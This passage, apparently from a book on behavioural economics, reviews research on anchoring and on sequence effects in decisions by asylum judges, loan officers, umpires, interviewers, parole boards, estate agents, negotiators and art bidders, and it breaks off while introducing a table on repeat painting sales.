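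Researchers disagree about how to measure demand chasing, the tendency to move orders towards the last demand, though they accept that it may occur. Simple counts of such moves are poor evidence. The claim that some people chase more than others is also hard to assess. *Individual differences in the newsvendor problem* (Moritz, Hill and Donohue, 2013) reports less chasing at high and medium margins among people who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the habit of checking a quick first answer. A faulty measure could produce the same result if those people simply ordered more steadily.

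### Why practice helps so little

Schweitzer and Cachon's students didn't order significantly better over successive rounds. Those in the second experiment made the same mistakes even though they had studied the newsvendor problem in a course the year before.

The arithmetic of the task explains much of this. For the product that costs 3, ordering 225 units instead of 177, the students' average, costs 144 francs more and pays off only if demand is above 189, so the smaller order earns more in about 63 per cent of rounds. The order of 225 is still better on average because it earns up to 432 francs more when demand is high and at most 144 francs less when demand is low. For the product that costs 9, an order of 134 earns more than an order of 75, the best on average, in 60 per cent of rounds.

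The better order resembles the gambles in the button experiments, which were better on average but disappointing most of the time. A seller who judges by the last few rounds will draw the wrong conclusion, even from accurate results. A seller who orders 225 still ends up behind about one time in four over 15 rounds, but is almost certain to be ahead over 300.

Moderate amounts of extra practice and information have not removed the pull to the centre. As Davis and Flicker recount, Bolton and Katok (2008) still found it after 100 rounds, when participants had only three orders to choose from, and when they saw what every possible order would have earned. It also persisted when participants had to keep the same order for ten periods, which should have averaged out some of the luck. Bolton, Ockenfels and Thonemann (2012) found it in first-year students, graduate students and professional purchasing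 managers.

*Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (2025), by the economist Cary Deck and co-authors, reports an experiment with far more feedback. According to *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, participants chose a stock level, saw a new result every few seconds and could change the level at any time. They went through hundreds of results in a short session, and their orders moved closer to the best ones. Purchasing managers rarely see hundreds of results for the same product under the same conditions, even over years of experience, so this kind of learning is probably uncommon at work.

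### Whether an anchor fades

Unlike sellers, who learn what they earned, people who decide how much a keyboard is worth to them get no such feedback. They do have time to reconsider, though, and can forget an arbitrary number. In the willingness-to-pay experiments described earlier, participants gave prices only minutes after the anchor. Yoon and Fong (2019), in *Uninformative Anchors Have Persistent Effects on Valuation Judgments*, asked for valuations again weeks later.

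The first experiment followed the usual procedure, with 150 students, six products and a random price as the anchor. Each student had a 5 per cent chance that one decision would count. Each extra dollar in the anchor raised their offers by 24 cents. A week later the effect had fallen to about 12 cents, and it was still about that size after four or eight weeks. In two online experiments, with 628 and 362 people, the effects were 31 and 33 cents at first and 12 and 14 cents a week later.

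Only 41 of the 146 students who tried to recall the anchor got it right, and the lasting effect was no stronger among them. People were also not simply repeating an earlier price to seem consistent. In the first session of the second experiment, half the participants said only whether they would buy at the random price, and they did not name their own price until a week later. Their offers were as strongly anchored as those of people who had named a price straight away.

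The effects of low anchors lasted longer than those of high ones, much as low anchors had more influence in the pay-what-you-want studies. In the third experiment, people given a low anchor initially offered 18 dollars less than people given no anchor, and 13 dollars less a week later. People given a high anchor initially offered 5 dollars more than those given none, but the difference had vanished a week later.

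Yoon and Fong suggest that an anchor briefly distorts the answer and also has a lasting effect on what the product seems to be worth. However, Ioannidis and colleagues' objection to Yoon's other experiments applies here too, since people could have taken the random price for a hint. Someone who did so might reasonably continue to believe, for example, that keyboards like this are cheap, even after forgetting the number.

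Trading with other people gives feedback that private valuation lacks. The Amsterdam wine experiment had no anchoring for trading to remove, and the prices people asked after trading depended partly on their own first price and partly on the prices they had seen. The weight on their own first price was 0.64 in markets of two people and 0.47 in markets of eight. Anchoring did last in Ariely and colleagues' auction for unpleasant sounds, but bidders couldn't learn from each other's bids while the auction ran.

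Markets may weaken the effect of an anchor that only a few traders have seen, because the other traders' prices pull theirs back. If all the traders have seen the same anchor, they can agree on a price that is just as distorted.

### Results that hide the mistake

Feedback corrects an anchor only if it reveals a better answer often enough for luck to average out. Deck's participants received such feedback, but people valuing a keyboard did not. Recency bias is harder to correct with feedback, because more results also give people more recent events to overreact to. People need to judge the results together as one long record instead of changing course after each one.

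Sellers in shops usually get worse feedback than subjects in the laboratory. Schweitzer and Cachon told their students the full demand in every round, even when they had sold out. A real seller who orders 177 units and sells them all learns only that demand was at least 177. With demand between 1 and 300, the seller would sell out in about 41 per cent of rounds, and average sales would be about 125 although average demand is 150. A seller who mistook sales for demand would anchor on a figure that is too low, and cutting the order in response would lower average sales further.

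Schweitzer and Cachon therefore suggest separating the forecast from the order. A manager would estimate demand, and a formula would turn the estimate into an order, much as the clothing retailer L.L. Bean did. This protects the order from the pull to the centre, but it does not protect the forecast. Managers who dislike the formula's orders could change their forecasts to get the ones they want.

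## How one case affects the next

Many professionals judge a series of separate cases, such as asylum claims, loan applications or job interviews, where one case has no bearing on the next. The updating rule should therefore give the previous case a weight of zero. Field studies often find that the previous case does affect the decision, usually in the opposite direction from anchoring. After a yes, the next case is slightly less likely to get a yes. Economists call this negative autocorrelation.

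### Testing for an influence of the last case

The standard test is a regression of each decision on the one before it:

decision = constant + b × previous decision + controls + error

A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so b is the change in the probability of a yes when the previous decision was a yes rather than a no. If cases arrive in random order and people judge each on its merits, b is zero. Decisions alternate too much if b is negative and repeat too much if it is positive.

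The controls matter because people differ in leniency. Suppose two judges hear equal numbers of cases in random order and decide each one independently of the last. One grants 80 per cent of claims and the other 20 per cent. When their records are pooled, 80 per cent of the grants come from the lenient judge, so the decision after a grant is another grant 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the time. After a denial, the next decision is a grant only 32 per cent of the time. A researcher who ignored leniency would estimate b at 0.36 and wrongly conclude that judges tend to repeat themselves. Real judges can differ this much. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, note that in one four-year period at the New York immigration court, two judges granted asylum in fewer than 10 per cent of their cases and three others in more than 80 per cent.

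Comparing each decision with the judge's own average creates the opposite error when there are few decisions. If a judge granted five claims out of ten, four of the other nine decisions are grants when a grant is left out, and five are when a denial is left out. Even a judge who decided by coin flip would therefore seem to alternate. Chen and colleagues avoid this by leaving the current decision out of their measures of leniency, which are the number of grants among the judge's previous five decisions and the judge's average in similar cases.

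Researchers also have to control for case quality, because neighbouring cases can resemble each other. A war may bring many refugees with strong claims to one court in the same month, so grants will cluster there for good reason. This clustering raises b, the estimated effect of one decision on the next, and can hide a tendency to alternate.

### Asylum judges, loan officers and umpires

Chen and colleagues applied the test in three settings. The first was the US immigration courts, with 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 judges. Each court assigns cases to its judges at random, and the judges hear them in the order of filing, with few exceptions. They also controlled for recent decisions by other judges in the same court, which should reflect any change in the strength of the claims. The researchers could not tell whether a particular decision was right.

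The second setting was an experiment in India by Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper. Bank loan officers with an average of ten years' experience each judged sets of six real past loan applications in random order. The researchers knew which loans had been repaid, so they could identify mistakes. The officers knew that their decisions would not affect any borrower, and they were paid differently depending on their group.

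The third was Major League Baseball. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire must call it a strike if it crossed a defined zone above home plate and a ball if it did not. Cameras recorded where about 1.5 million such pitches crossed the plate. Pitchers choose where to throw, so the order isn't random, but the researchers could control for each pitch's location. Any influence of the last call that remains after that control is a mistake.

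| Decision-makers | Fall in the chance of a yes after a yes, all cases | The same fall in a narrower group |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | 0.5 points | 3.3 points (same day, same type of case, no judges with extreme grant rates) |
| Loan officers paid for every approval | 8.1 points | 22.5 points (officers who approve 30 to 70 per cent of loans) |
| Umpires | 0.9 points | 3.5 points (consecutive pitches near the edge of the zone) |

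The figure for all asylum cases is only weakly significant. The effect was clearer after Chen and colleagues excluded judges who grant or deny nearly every claim of a given type, because the previous case can rarely change those judges' decisions.

The regression also gives the share of decisions that the bias reverses. If a is the overall rate of yes decisions, a person is too strict after a yes by b × (1 − a), ignoring the minus sign, and too lenient after a no by b × a. Weighting these by how often each occurs gives:

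share reversed = 2 × b × a × (1 − a)

For the loan officers in the first column, b is 0.081 and a is 0.81, so the formula implies that the order of the files changed about 2.5 per cent of decisions. The share was about 9 per cent for the narrower group of officers, 1.6 per cent for the narrower group of asylum cases and about 0.4 per cent for all umpires' calls.

The loan experiment has a flaw that could produce the same pattern. Most sets of six files contained four good loans and two bad ones, as the experimenters had planned. In those sets, the chance that the next loan was good was 60 per cent after a good loan and 80 per cent after a bad one, so an officer who noticed this would be right to alternate. But the officers were told only that the files came from a large pool, and those with the most to gain from noticing alternated least. The composition of the sets can't explain much on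 its own either. Officers approved 78 per cent of the good loans and 62 per cent of the bad ones, a difference too small to lower the approval rate after an approval by even one point. Controlling for the quality of the current loan left the result almost unchanged.

### What makes the effect larger or smaller

The bias was much weaker when loan officers were paid for accuracy. Officers in the group with the clear bias earned 20 rupees for every loan they approved, good or bad, and nothing for a rejection. In the other two groups, approving a bad loan earned nothing in one and cost 100 rupees in the other, and officers overall showed no reliable negative autocorrelation. Those with moderate approval rates still showed it, at about 5 percentage points. Payment reduced bias more here than in the anchoring experiments on factual questions, perhaps because loan officers who put in more effort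 can learn more from the file.

The previous decision also appeared to matter less when officers spent longer on a file. The estimates imply that an officer who spent one minute on an application was about 13 percentage points less likely to approve it if they had approved the previous one, and that this gap closed at a little over four minutes. However, officers chose how long to spend, so those who took longer may have differed in other ways.

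The fall was about 1.6 points for asylum judges with more than eight years' experience, against 4.8 for those with less. Individual judges also alternated less as they gained experience. They may have learned to get more out of the evidence in each case, and so relied less on what they expected beforehand, without understanding chance any better.

The umpires' results fit that interpretation. When the pitch was clearly inside or outside the zone, a previous strike lowered the chance of another by only 0.2 percentage points. More accurate umpires also alternated their calls less, though even they have little information for judging a pitch that passes within an inch of the edge.

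The asylum effect was about twice as large when the previous case was on the same day as when it was on the day before, though chance could explain that difference. The effect was about three times as large when both applicants had the same nationality. Umpires alternated their calls more between consecutive pitches than between pitches separated by a swing.

The effect was stronger after streaks. A judge was 5.5 points less likely to grant a claim after two grants than after two denials. Compared with the same baseline of two denials, the gap was 3.7 points after a denial and then a grant, and close to zero after a grant and then a denial. The latest decision therefore mattered more than the one before it, so this is a recency effect as well as negative autocorrelation.

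### The gambler's fallacy and its rivals

Chen and colleagues think the best explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance evens out quickly, so that a run of heads makes tails more likely. They adapt a model by the economist Matthew Rabin in which people think of cases as balls drawn from a small urn and not put back. A judge who grants 30 per cent of claims might imagine three good claims in every ten. After finding one good claim, the judge expects two among the remaining nine, or 22 per cent. After a weak claim, the judge expects three in nine, or 33 per cent. The judge then combines this mistaken expectation with the evidence in the next case. The clearer the evidence, the less the expectation matters, as with the umpires.

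The main rival to the gambler's fallacy as an explanation is a contrast effect. Under the gambler's fallacy, a judge expects a weaker case after a strong one, before seeing it, while a contrast effect arises only when the judge compares the two cases. Records of decisions don't show when the judgement changed.

Chen and colleagues tried an indirect test. If people contrast cases, a very strong claim should lower the next applicant's chances more than a barely successful one, even though both were approved. Among the asylum judges and loan officers, the strength of the previous case made no reliable difference once the researchers accounted for the decision itself. That favours the gambler's fallacy, but only weakly, because their measures of case strength were imperfect and a more elaborate version of the fallacy also predicts a stronger reaction to a clearer case. In baseball, umpires alternated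 slightly more after an obvious strike than after a borderline one, as contrast would predict.

Quotas are easier to rule out as an explanation. None of the three groups had an official limit on yes decisions, but people could set their own. Someone keeping to a quota would react to the number of recent yes decisions, not to whether the latest one was a yes. The judges and umpires reacted to the latest decision even when the number of recent yes decisions was the same. The loan officers did not, so the evidence against private quotas is weaker for them.

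Learning is also unlikely to be the explanation. A newcomer might sensibly become stricter after approving several weak cases, but these decision-makers had years of practice, and baseball's rules define the strike zone. Umpires also do not seem to be making up for bad calls by favouring the other side next time, because they would then have alternated most after their mistakes. The effect was 1.8 points after a correct call and 0.7 after an incorrect one.

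The two remaining explanations are the gambler's fallacy and contrast, and researchers can't distinguish them using the three settings. To do so, they need to observe people's expectations before the next case arrives, which is possible with share prices.

### Earnings news after other companies' news

When a US company announces its quarterly profits, its share price usually moves according to how far they exceed or fall short of expectations. Hartzmark and Shue's *A Tough Act to Follow* (2017) examined whether the price reaction also depends on what larger companies announced on the previous trading day. Companies usually set their announcement dates weeks ahead, so whether a company's announcement follows good or bad news is largely a matter of chance.

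In a study of earnings announcements, other companies' news from the day before affected how investors reacted to a company's own. Among companies with the same earnings surprise, the return around the announcement was 0.53 percentage points lower when the previous day's news was in the best tenth than when it was in the worst tenth. For a company worth 10 billion dollars, that is a difference of 53 million dollars. Good news the day before lowered the reaction by about the same amount whether the company's own news was good or bad.

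Hartzmark and Shue found evidence against the explanation that yesterday's news contains information about today's company. If investors conclude from a large retailer's strong profits that it has taken customers from a rival that reports the next day, the rival's share price should fall as soon as the retailer's news is out. They found no such movement the day before the rival reported. Earlier surprises also did not predict the next day's surprises once the researchers allowed for slower trends.

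The effect disappeared over the next 50 trading days, as one would expect of a mistake that the market gradually corrects. If investors had been reacting late to real information, the price change should have lasted. The researchers found that an investor could have exploited the pattern among the largest fifth of companies by buying those due to report after a day of bad news and betting against those due to report after a day of good news. The abnormal return was roughly 15 per cent a year.

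The lack of price movement the day before also counts against the gambler's fallacy. Investors who expected bad news to follow good news would have lowered the next company's share price before it reported. The price changed only once investors had seen both announcements, which points to contrast. Surprises from two or three days earlier had no significant effect, nor did surprises announced on the following days, which could not have influenced the reaction. Within the same day, prominent morning announcements affected reactions to afternoon ones.

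The evidence for contrast is stronger here than in the asylum courts because the prices record what investors thought before the second case. It is still indirect, because Hartzmark and Shue observed prices rather than individual investors' opinions. They therefore had to test other explanations one at a time, such as changes in risk or a shortage of money to correct mispricing, and found no support for them.

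### Interviews

Interviewers may compare each candidate with the last, or they may try to keep their scores balanced over a day. Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, examined 9,323 interviews for an MBA programme by 31 interviewers, who saw an average of 4.5 applicants on each day they interviewed and scored them from 1 to 5. When the average score an interviewer had already given that day was 0.75 points (one standard deviation) higher, the next applicant scored about 0.075 points lower. An applicant would have needed 30 more points on the GMAT, the standard admission test, to make up the difference.

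Simonsohn and Gino attribute this to narrow bracketing, in which interviewers treat each day's applicants as a separate group and avoid giving that group too many high or low scores, even though only the whole year's applicants need to be balanced. The effect grew as the day went on, as this explanation predicts. Applicants' test scores and work experience were unrelated to the scores of those before them, so the schedule did not alternate strong and weak applicants.

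To test for contrast, Simonsohn and Gino looked at five separate ratings of qualities such as communication skills. They expected contrast to be strongest there, because it's easier to compare two people's speech than their overall merit. None of the five ratings showed a significant effect, but this is weak evidence against contrast. The estimate for the average of the five was −0.051 (p = 0.223), which is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the −0.088 found for the overall score.

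Simonsohn obtained the data for this study through Gino, whose other papers have since faced allegations of data manipulation. On Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report on the origin of their data, Simonsohn wrote in 2023 that a partial check had found no sign of tampering. He could not compare the data with the original records because the university no longer had access to them.

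A larger study makes the general finding less dependent on that dataset. *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) covers about 29,000 interviews for a German study grant and about 8,000 for jobs at a consulting company. In both settings the order of the candidates was as good as random, and there was no explicit quota. Three people assessed each candidate independently, so when the researchers studied one interviewer's bias, they could measure the candidate's quality from the other two ratings. They preregistered their main analysis of the grant interviews.

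Candidates did worse when their interviewer's other candidates were stronger, and the previous candidate mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate. After a yes vote, the next candidate was about 15 per cent less likely to get a yes in the grant interviews and about 40 per cent less likely in the job interviews. These are relative falls, so they aren't directly comparable with the percentage-point figures for the asylum judges. The bias also affected the committees' final decisions. If one of a candidate's two interviewers had just given someone else a yes, the candidate's chance of admission or a job offer fell by about a fifth.

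The effect was stronger when two consecutive candidates had the same gender or field of study, and weaker after longer breaks. It also shrank as interviewers saw more candidates in a session, which may explain why it was larger in the job interviews, where each interviewer saw three people instead of twelve. Simonsohn and Gino found the opposite trend over the day, but they measured the influence of all earlier scores together. That combined influence can grow even while the influence of the last score falls.

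Radbruch and Schiprowski favour contrast over the gambler's fallacy as an explanation. They propose that interviewers compare each candidate with a standard made up of the people who come to mind, and that recent and similar people come to mind most easily. Their evidence supports this: the previous candidate's quality on one dimension affected the next candidate's rating on that dimension more than on others. An interviewer who merely expected a weaker candidate after a strong one would have less reason to lower one rating in particular. This contradicts Simonsohn and Gino's conclusion from their separate ratings, and the newer test used a much larger sample.

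The grant programme's information campaign did not reduce the bias, and neither did experience from earlier sessions. The bias also remained even though interviewers could revise their provisional ratings at the end. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest reordering the candidates, adding independent assessments or flagging the ratings most likely to be distorted for discussion. They expect such changes to reduce the bias but not eliminate it.

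### Parole hearings and meal breaks

All these results depend on an order that is random or that researchers can control for. A famous study of parole hearings shows how much can go wrong when neither condition holds. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, whose two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 per cent at the start of a session to nearly zero by the end, then returned to about 65 per cent after the break. The researchers suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then fall back on the easier choice of leaving the prisoner in jail.

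They argued that the order of cases was effectively random. It depended mainly on when prisoners' lawyers arrived, and judges chose when to take a break without knowing the details of the next case. The seriousness of the crime, earlier prison terms and other recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with a prisoner's place in the session.

Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed lawyers, prison staff and a parole judge, who said that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded in 15 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for prisoners with a lawyer. This order would make rulings harsher towards the end of a session even if judges never tired. But it can't explain the whole pattern. Even if every prisoner with a lawyer went before every prisoner without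 one, the success rate would fall only from 35 to 15 per cent, whereas the observed rate fell from 65 per cent to nearly zero. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they controlled for legal representation.

Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed that the pattern could arise even if the cases came in random order and the judge was perfectly consistent. Rulings in the prisoner's favour took 7.4 minutes on average and the others 5.2. Suppose a judge wants to stop at a certain time and avoids starting a case that looks too long. With five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the cases that will end favourably would fit, compared with 46 per cent of the others. If 36 per cent of all cases deserve a favourable ruling, the share among those that still fit is:

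(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 0.13

Even if a judge treats every prisoner the same, the last rulings before a break will look harsh when longer cases, which succeed more often, move to the next session. Those cases also raise the success rate at the start of that session. In Glöckner's simulations, this produced a decline in the success rate much like the one in the real data.

This explanation works only if judges, or the staff who bring in the cases, can roughly predict how long the next case will take. Danziger and colleagues say that judges did not know the details in advance, although the amount of paperwork or the presence of a lawyer could give a hint. When Glöckner's simulations assumed no foresight, the decline appeared only if he dropped the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and let successive rulings resemble each other slightly.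 Even then, the decline was only about 15 per cent.

Two of the original researchers returned to the same setting in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which analysed new data on 804 parole rulings and kept all positions in the session. The success rate fell from about 60 to about 30 per cent, a smaller decline than in the first study. With controls, each later position lowered a prisoner's chance by 1.4 percentage points. Prisoners later in a session were again less likely to have a lawyer, but the decline remained when the researchers allowed for this. The other characteristics they checked were balanced. They also tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little support for them.

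The new data strengthen the evidence that some decline is real, but also that it was never as steep as the famous graph shows. They don't show that hunger or tiredness causes the decline, and the researchers leave the mechanism open. A better test needs an order that nobody involved can influence. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, a study of bank credit officers, comes closer because an electronic system set the order of the files. Its researchers also checked whether customers' repayment rates varied with the time of the decision, which would have revealed whether riskier applications came up at certain hours.

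### When decisions repeat instead of alternating

In the parole data, a grant was followed by another grant more often than position in the session alone would predict. Meier and colleagues mention this only in passing, but it is the opposite of the pattern in the asylum courts. If the earlier ruling influenced the later one, the judges showed assimilation, possibly because one favourable ruling made them see the next prisoner more favourably. Consecutive prisoners may instead have been alike in ways the researchers could not measure. For example, if the boards heard one prison's cases together, neighbouring prisoners may have had similar records. Successive decisions can resemble each other in other settings too, including among physicians.

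Similarity between cases has two effects in these studies. When researchers can't measure it, it makes consecutive decisions look as if they repeat. When the order of cases is random, it seems to increase contrast, as with asylum seekers of the same nationality or candidates in the same field. Researchers can't tell whether a positive correlation between consecutive decisions reflects assimilation without separating these effects.

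Research that Simonsohn and Gino cite suggests that the direction of the effect also depends on how extreme the earlier candidate was and on how people compare the two candidates. People who look for similarities tend towards assimilation, while those who look for differences tend towards contrast. This could explain why earlier numbers and earlier cases have such different effects. A person estimating an unfamiliar length can use an earlier number as a possible answer, which pulls the estimate towards it. An interviewer has plenty of evidence about the next candidate but needs a standard to judge it against, and the last candidate becomes that standard because they are the easiest to remember. No study here varied how people used the earlier item, so this remains a plausible reading of separate results.

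## Prices and forecasts that stay close to earlier figures

Buyers of houses, paintings and companies usually see an earlier price before they decide what to pay, and economists know last month's figures when they forecast the next ones. Final prices and forecasts tend to stay close to these earlier figures. Most of these anchors are informative, so staying close to them is a bias only when people give them more weight than they deserve as evidence. Experimenters can change the figure shown for the same house, but researchers who use sales records have to work out how much weight the figure deserves.

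### Estate agents and the asking price

Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) ran the best-known experiment on house prices. Dozens of estate agents each inspected one of two houses for sale in Tucson, Arizona, which appraisers had valued at 74,900 and 135,000 dollars. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* reports that the agents had 20 minutes for the visit and received a ten-page packet of the information they would normally use, including details of recent sales nearby. The packets for each house differed only in the asking price, which was either about 4 per cent or 11 to 12 per cent above or below the appraisal.

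Each agent then estimated the house's appraised value, a suitable asking price, a reasonable price for a buyer to pay and the lowest offer they would accept as the seller. The table gives the average answers for the more expensive house, in dollars.

| Agents' estimate | Packet price 119,900 | Packet price 129,900 | Packet price 139,900 | Packet price 149,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appraised value | 114,204 | 126,772 | 125,041 | 128,754 |
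| Suitable asking price | 117,745 | 127,836 | 128,530 | 130,981 |
| Reasonable purchase price | 111,454 | 123,209 | 124,653 | 127,318 |
| Lowest acceptable offer | 111,136 | 122,254 | 121,884 | 123,818 |

The highest and lowest asking prices were 30,000 dollars apart, and the agents' estimates of the appraised value differed by 14,550, an anchoring index of 0.49. The index for their other three answers was between 0.42 and 0.53. Most of the difference in estimated appraisals arose between the asking prices of 119,900 and 129,900 dollars. Between 129,900 and 149,900, the estimate rose by only 1,982, an index of 0.10. This unevenness may be due to chance, because dozens of agents were split across two houses and four prices, which made the groups small.

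Chapman and Johnson (1999) note in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* that the asking price also swayed students who took the same tour. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman puts the anchoring index at 41 per cent for the agents and 48 per cent for the students. When Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for their three main considerations, only one in ten mentioned the asking price. Some of the others may have been reluctant to admit using a figure someone else had supplied, but Plous thinks many were unaware of its influence.

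Because every agent saw the same house, its quality can't explain the difference in their estimates. The agents could still have been reasonable to rely on the asking price. They had no reason to suspect that the researchers had changed it, and an asking price normally reflects what the owner and another agent know about a house. An index of about 0.5 means that they gave the asking price as much weight as the tour and the rest of the packet combined. That seems like a lot, since the packet included recent sales from the neighbourhood, but it is impossible to tell how much of that weight was a mistake without knowing how well asking prices predicted values in Tucson.

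Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, put a similar question to 170 property specialists in Poland, including valuers, brokers, managers and academics. Five experts had first valued a flat from a short written description of it and of the local market, at an average of 217,000 zlotys with a standard deviation of about 13,000. The researchers then added a sentence to the description giving a "proposed" price of either 139,000 or 295,000 zlotys, six standard deviations below or above that average. The 90 people who saw the low price valued the flat at 195,882 on average, and the 80 who saw the high one at 267,508. The difference between these valuations, 71,626, divided by the 156,000 difference between the proposed prices gives an anchoring index of 0.46.

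A few very high answers, up to 550,000 zlotys, raised the average in the high group. The index calculated from the medians, 190,000 and 252,750, is 0.40. Some of the remaining gap could come from differences between the groups. The high-price group had a larger share of licensed valuers (54 per cent, against 38 per cent in the low-price group), and Kazak and colleagues do not explain how they assigned people to the groups. The flat had no address, so respondents couldn't look up nearby sales as a valuer would.

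Kazak and colleagues found no link between people's errors and their education or experience. They concluded that expertise gives no protection against anchoring, but their test can't show this. They measured error as the distance above or below 217,000 and pooled the high-anchor and low-anchor groups. If experienced people resisted the anchors better, their answers would be lower than other people's in the high-anchor group and higher in the low-anchor group. These differences would largely cancel out, so the correlation with experience would be close to zero. A valid test would compare the anchoring index of experienced and inexperienced people. Other professionals were also strongly anchored. The estate agents in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* had an index of 67 per cent.

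Actual sale prices depend far less on the asking price. In an analysis of more than 14,000 home sales that controlled for location, timing and recorded features, overpricing by 10 to 20 per cent raised the sale price of an average home by 117 to 163 dollars. A seller who asked 20,000 dollars too much for a 200,000-dollar house would therefore gain less than one cent for each extra dollar asked. Unrecorded features such as a new roof, which can raise both the asking price and the sale price, would tend to make even this estimate too high.

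Unlike an agent's opinion, a sale price also depends on competition among buyers. A high asking price may raise what each visitor thinks the house is worth but also keep some buyers from visiting, while a low one attracts more bidders, who can push the price up. The small effect on sale prices could therefore be a larger effect on opinions, partly offset by weaker competition. Researchers can't separate the two using sales data unless they also observe the number of bidders.

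Round numbers offer a cleaner test, because a one-dollar difference in list price is almost no evidence of a car's quality. BYU Marriott's *Housing Market Prices, Purchasing Decisions Being Driven by Unseen Forces* describes research in which a car with an original list price of $30,000 seemed more valuable at resale, years later, than one listed at $29,999. Buyers who treat the two differently are giving some weight to the number itself. But manufacturers and sellers choose these prices, and if those who pick round numbers tend to offer better goods, part of the difference in value would be real.

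### First offers in a negotiation

An asking price also serves as the first offer in a negotiation. *Expert property negotiators and pricing information, revisited* (Black, 1997) found that people familiar with property often set aside pricing information that was hard to use and based their expectations on the asking price. The wider question is whether negotiators gain by making the first offer and making it ambitious.

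*The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered meta-analysis of 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. It includes only offers made by the negotiators, not random numbers or outside estimates. In the table, a positive g means a better result for the person who made the first offer, or the more ambitious one. The last column gives the range that should contain the true effect in about 80 per cent of settings.

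| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval | Range of effects across settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value gained by moving first instead of second | 0.42 | 0.20 to 0.65 | −0.32 to 1.16 |
| Value gained with higher first offers, when negotiators chose the amount | 1.56 | 1.19 to 1.92 | 0.29 to 2.83 |
| Value gained with higher first offers, when experimenters set the amount | 1.14 | 0.73 to 1.55 | −0.12 to 2.40 |
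| Chance of reaching a deal after an ambitious offer | −0.42 | −0.73 to −0.11 | −0.83 to −0.01 |
| Satisfaction of the person who received an ambitious offer | −0.40 | −0.53 to −0.26 | −0.64 to −0.17 |

Making the first offer helps on average, but the effect varies widely across settings. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the first mover is worse off in roughly a quarter of settings. A seller who opens below what the buyer had planned to offer gives money away. In negotiations over several issues, an opening offer can also reveal that both sides want the same thing on one issue. The other side can then pretend to give way on that issue and ask for something in return. Petrowsky and colleagues found that the effects of first offers shrank as the number and variety of issues grew.

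The effect was larger when negotiators chose their own offers, as would be expected if sellers with stronger positions ask for more. When an experimenter sets the amount, the seller's position can't influence it, and the effect is still 1.14, so stronger positions can't explain that effect. Another rational explanation remains, because the person who hears the offer doesn't know that an experimenter set it. A high opening price may mean that the seller has other buyers or a high minimum. A buyer who responds with a higher counteroffer may be reasoning correctly from what such a price usually means, so the whole effect can't be counted as bias.

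The figures for value gained also cover only negotiations that ended in a deal. Suppose half of all buyers will pay 100 dollars and half will pay 120, whatever the seller's first offer. A moderate offer leads to a deal with all of them, at an average of 110 dollars. If an ambitious offer drives away the buyers who would pay 100, the average price rises to 120, although no buyer pays more. A seller who looks only at the average price will think the ambitious offer worked, but revenue from ten such buyers has fallen from 1,100 to 600 dollars. Only 13 of the 374 effects concern failed negotiations, so how often ambitious offers drive buyers away is much less certain than the prices in completed deals.

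Petrowsky and colleagues tested eight possible mechanisms at once to learn why first offers work. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,121 people in total, one about a single issue and one about several. Selective accessibility, the idea that a number calls to mind facts that fit it, best accounted for the effect on counteroffers, while anger accounted for failed deals and dissatisfaction. The selective accessibility result is hard to reconcile with the failed attempts to replicate that theory's central experiment. The result comes from a statistical analysis of what people thought and felt during the negotiation, and a buyer who had already decided on a high counteroffer might also find it easier to think of reasons for it.

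### Paintings that sold twice

In negotiation experiments, participants bargain over invented goods for an hour or less, whereas art auctions involve real bidders and large sums. At an auction, the earlier figure is the painting's last sale price, which the auction house usually tells buyers and which is listed in catalogues of past sales. The economists Alan Beggs and Kathryn Graddy (2009) asked whether, of two equally good Matisses, the one that last sold in a boom would now sell for more than the one that last sold in a slump.

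They could not just compare paintings with high and low past prices, because a high past price may reflect beauty or fame that the catalogue doesn't record. They therefore began by predicting a price for every painting. They estimated how price depended on the artist, size, date, medium, signature and half-year of sale, separately for about 12,000 Impressionist and Modern works auctioned in London and New York between 1980 and 1990 and for 3,447 contemporary works that Christie's auctioned in London between 1982 and 1994. The predictions explained between 74 and 83 per cent of the variation in prices.

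For a painting that had sold before, they made two comparisons with its last price. The gap between the last price and the prediction *for that earlier date* shows how much more bidders paid than the recorded features justified, and so measures hidden quality. The gap between the last price and the prediction *for today* also contains hidden quality, but it changes with the market as well. If the market has risen since the last sale, the old price looks low by today's standards even if the painting was worth exactly what it fetched. The two gaps differ only because the market has moved, and that difference is what identifies anchoring. With all prices in logarithms, the equation is:

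price today = μ × prediction for today + λ × (last price − prediction for today) + ξ × (last price − prediction for the last sale)

If bidders use the last price only to judge quality, ξ will be positive and λ will be zero. If μ is 1 and there is no hidden quality, the equation reduces to the updating rule, where the last price is the old belief, the prediction is the new item and λ is the anchoring index.

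For the Impressionist works, Beggs and Graddy estimated λ at 0.71 and ξ at 0.26. The table applies these estimates to three paintings, each with a predicted price today of 100,000 pounds based on its recorded features. The calculations use a μ of 1 and the same time since the last sale for all three.

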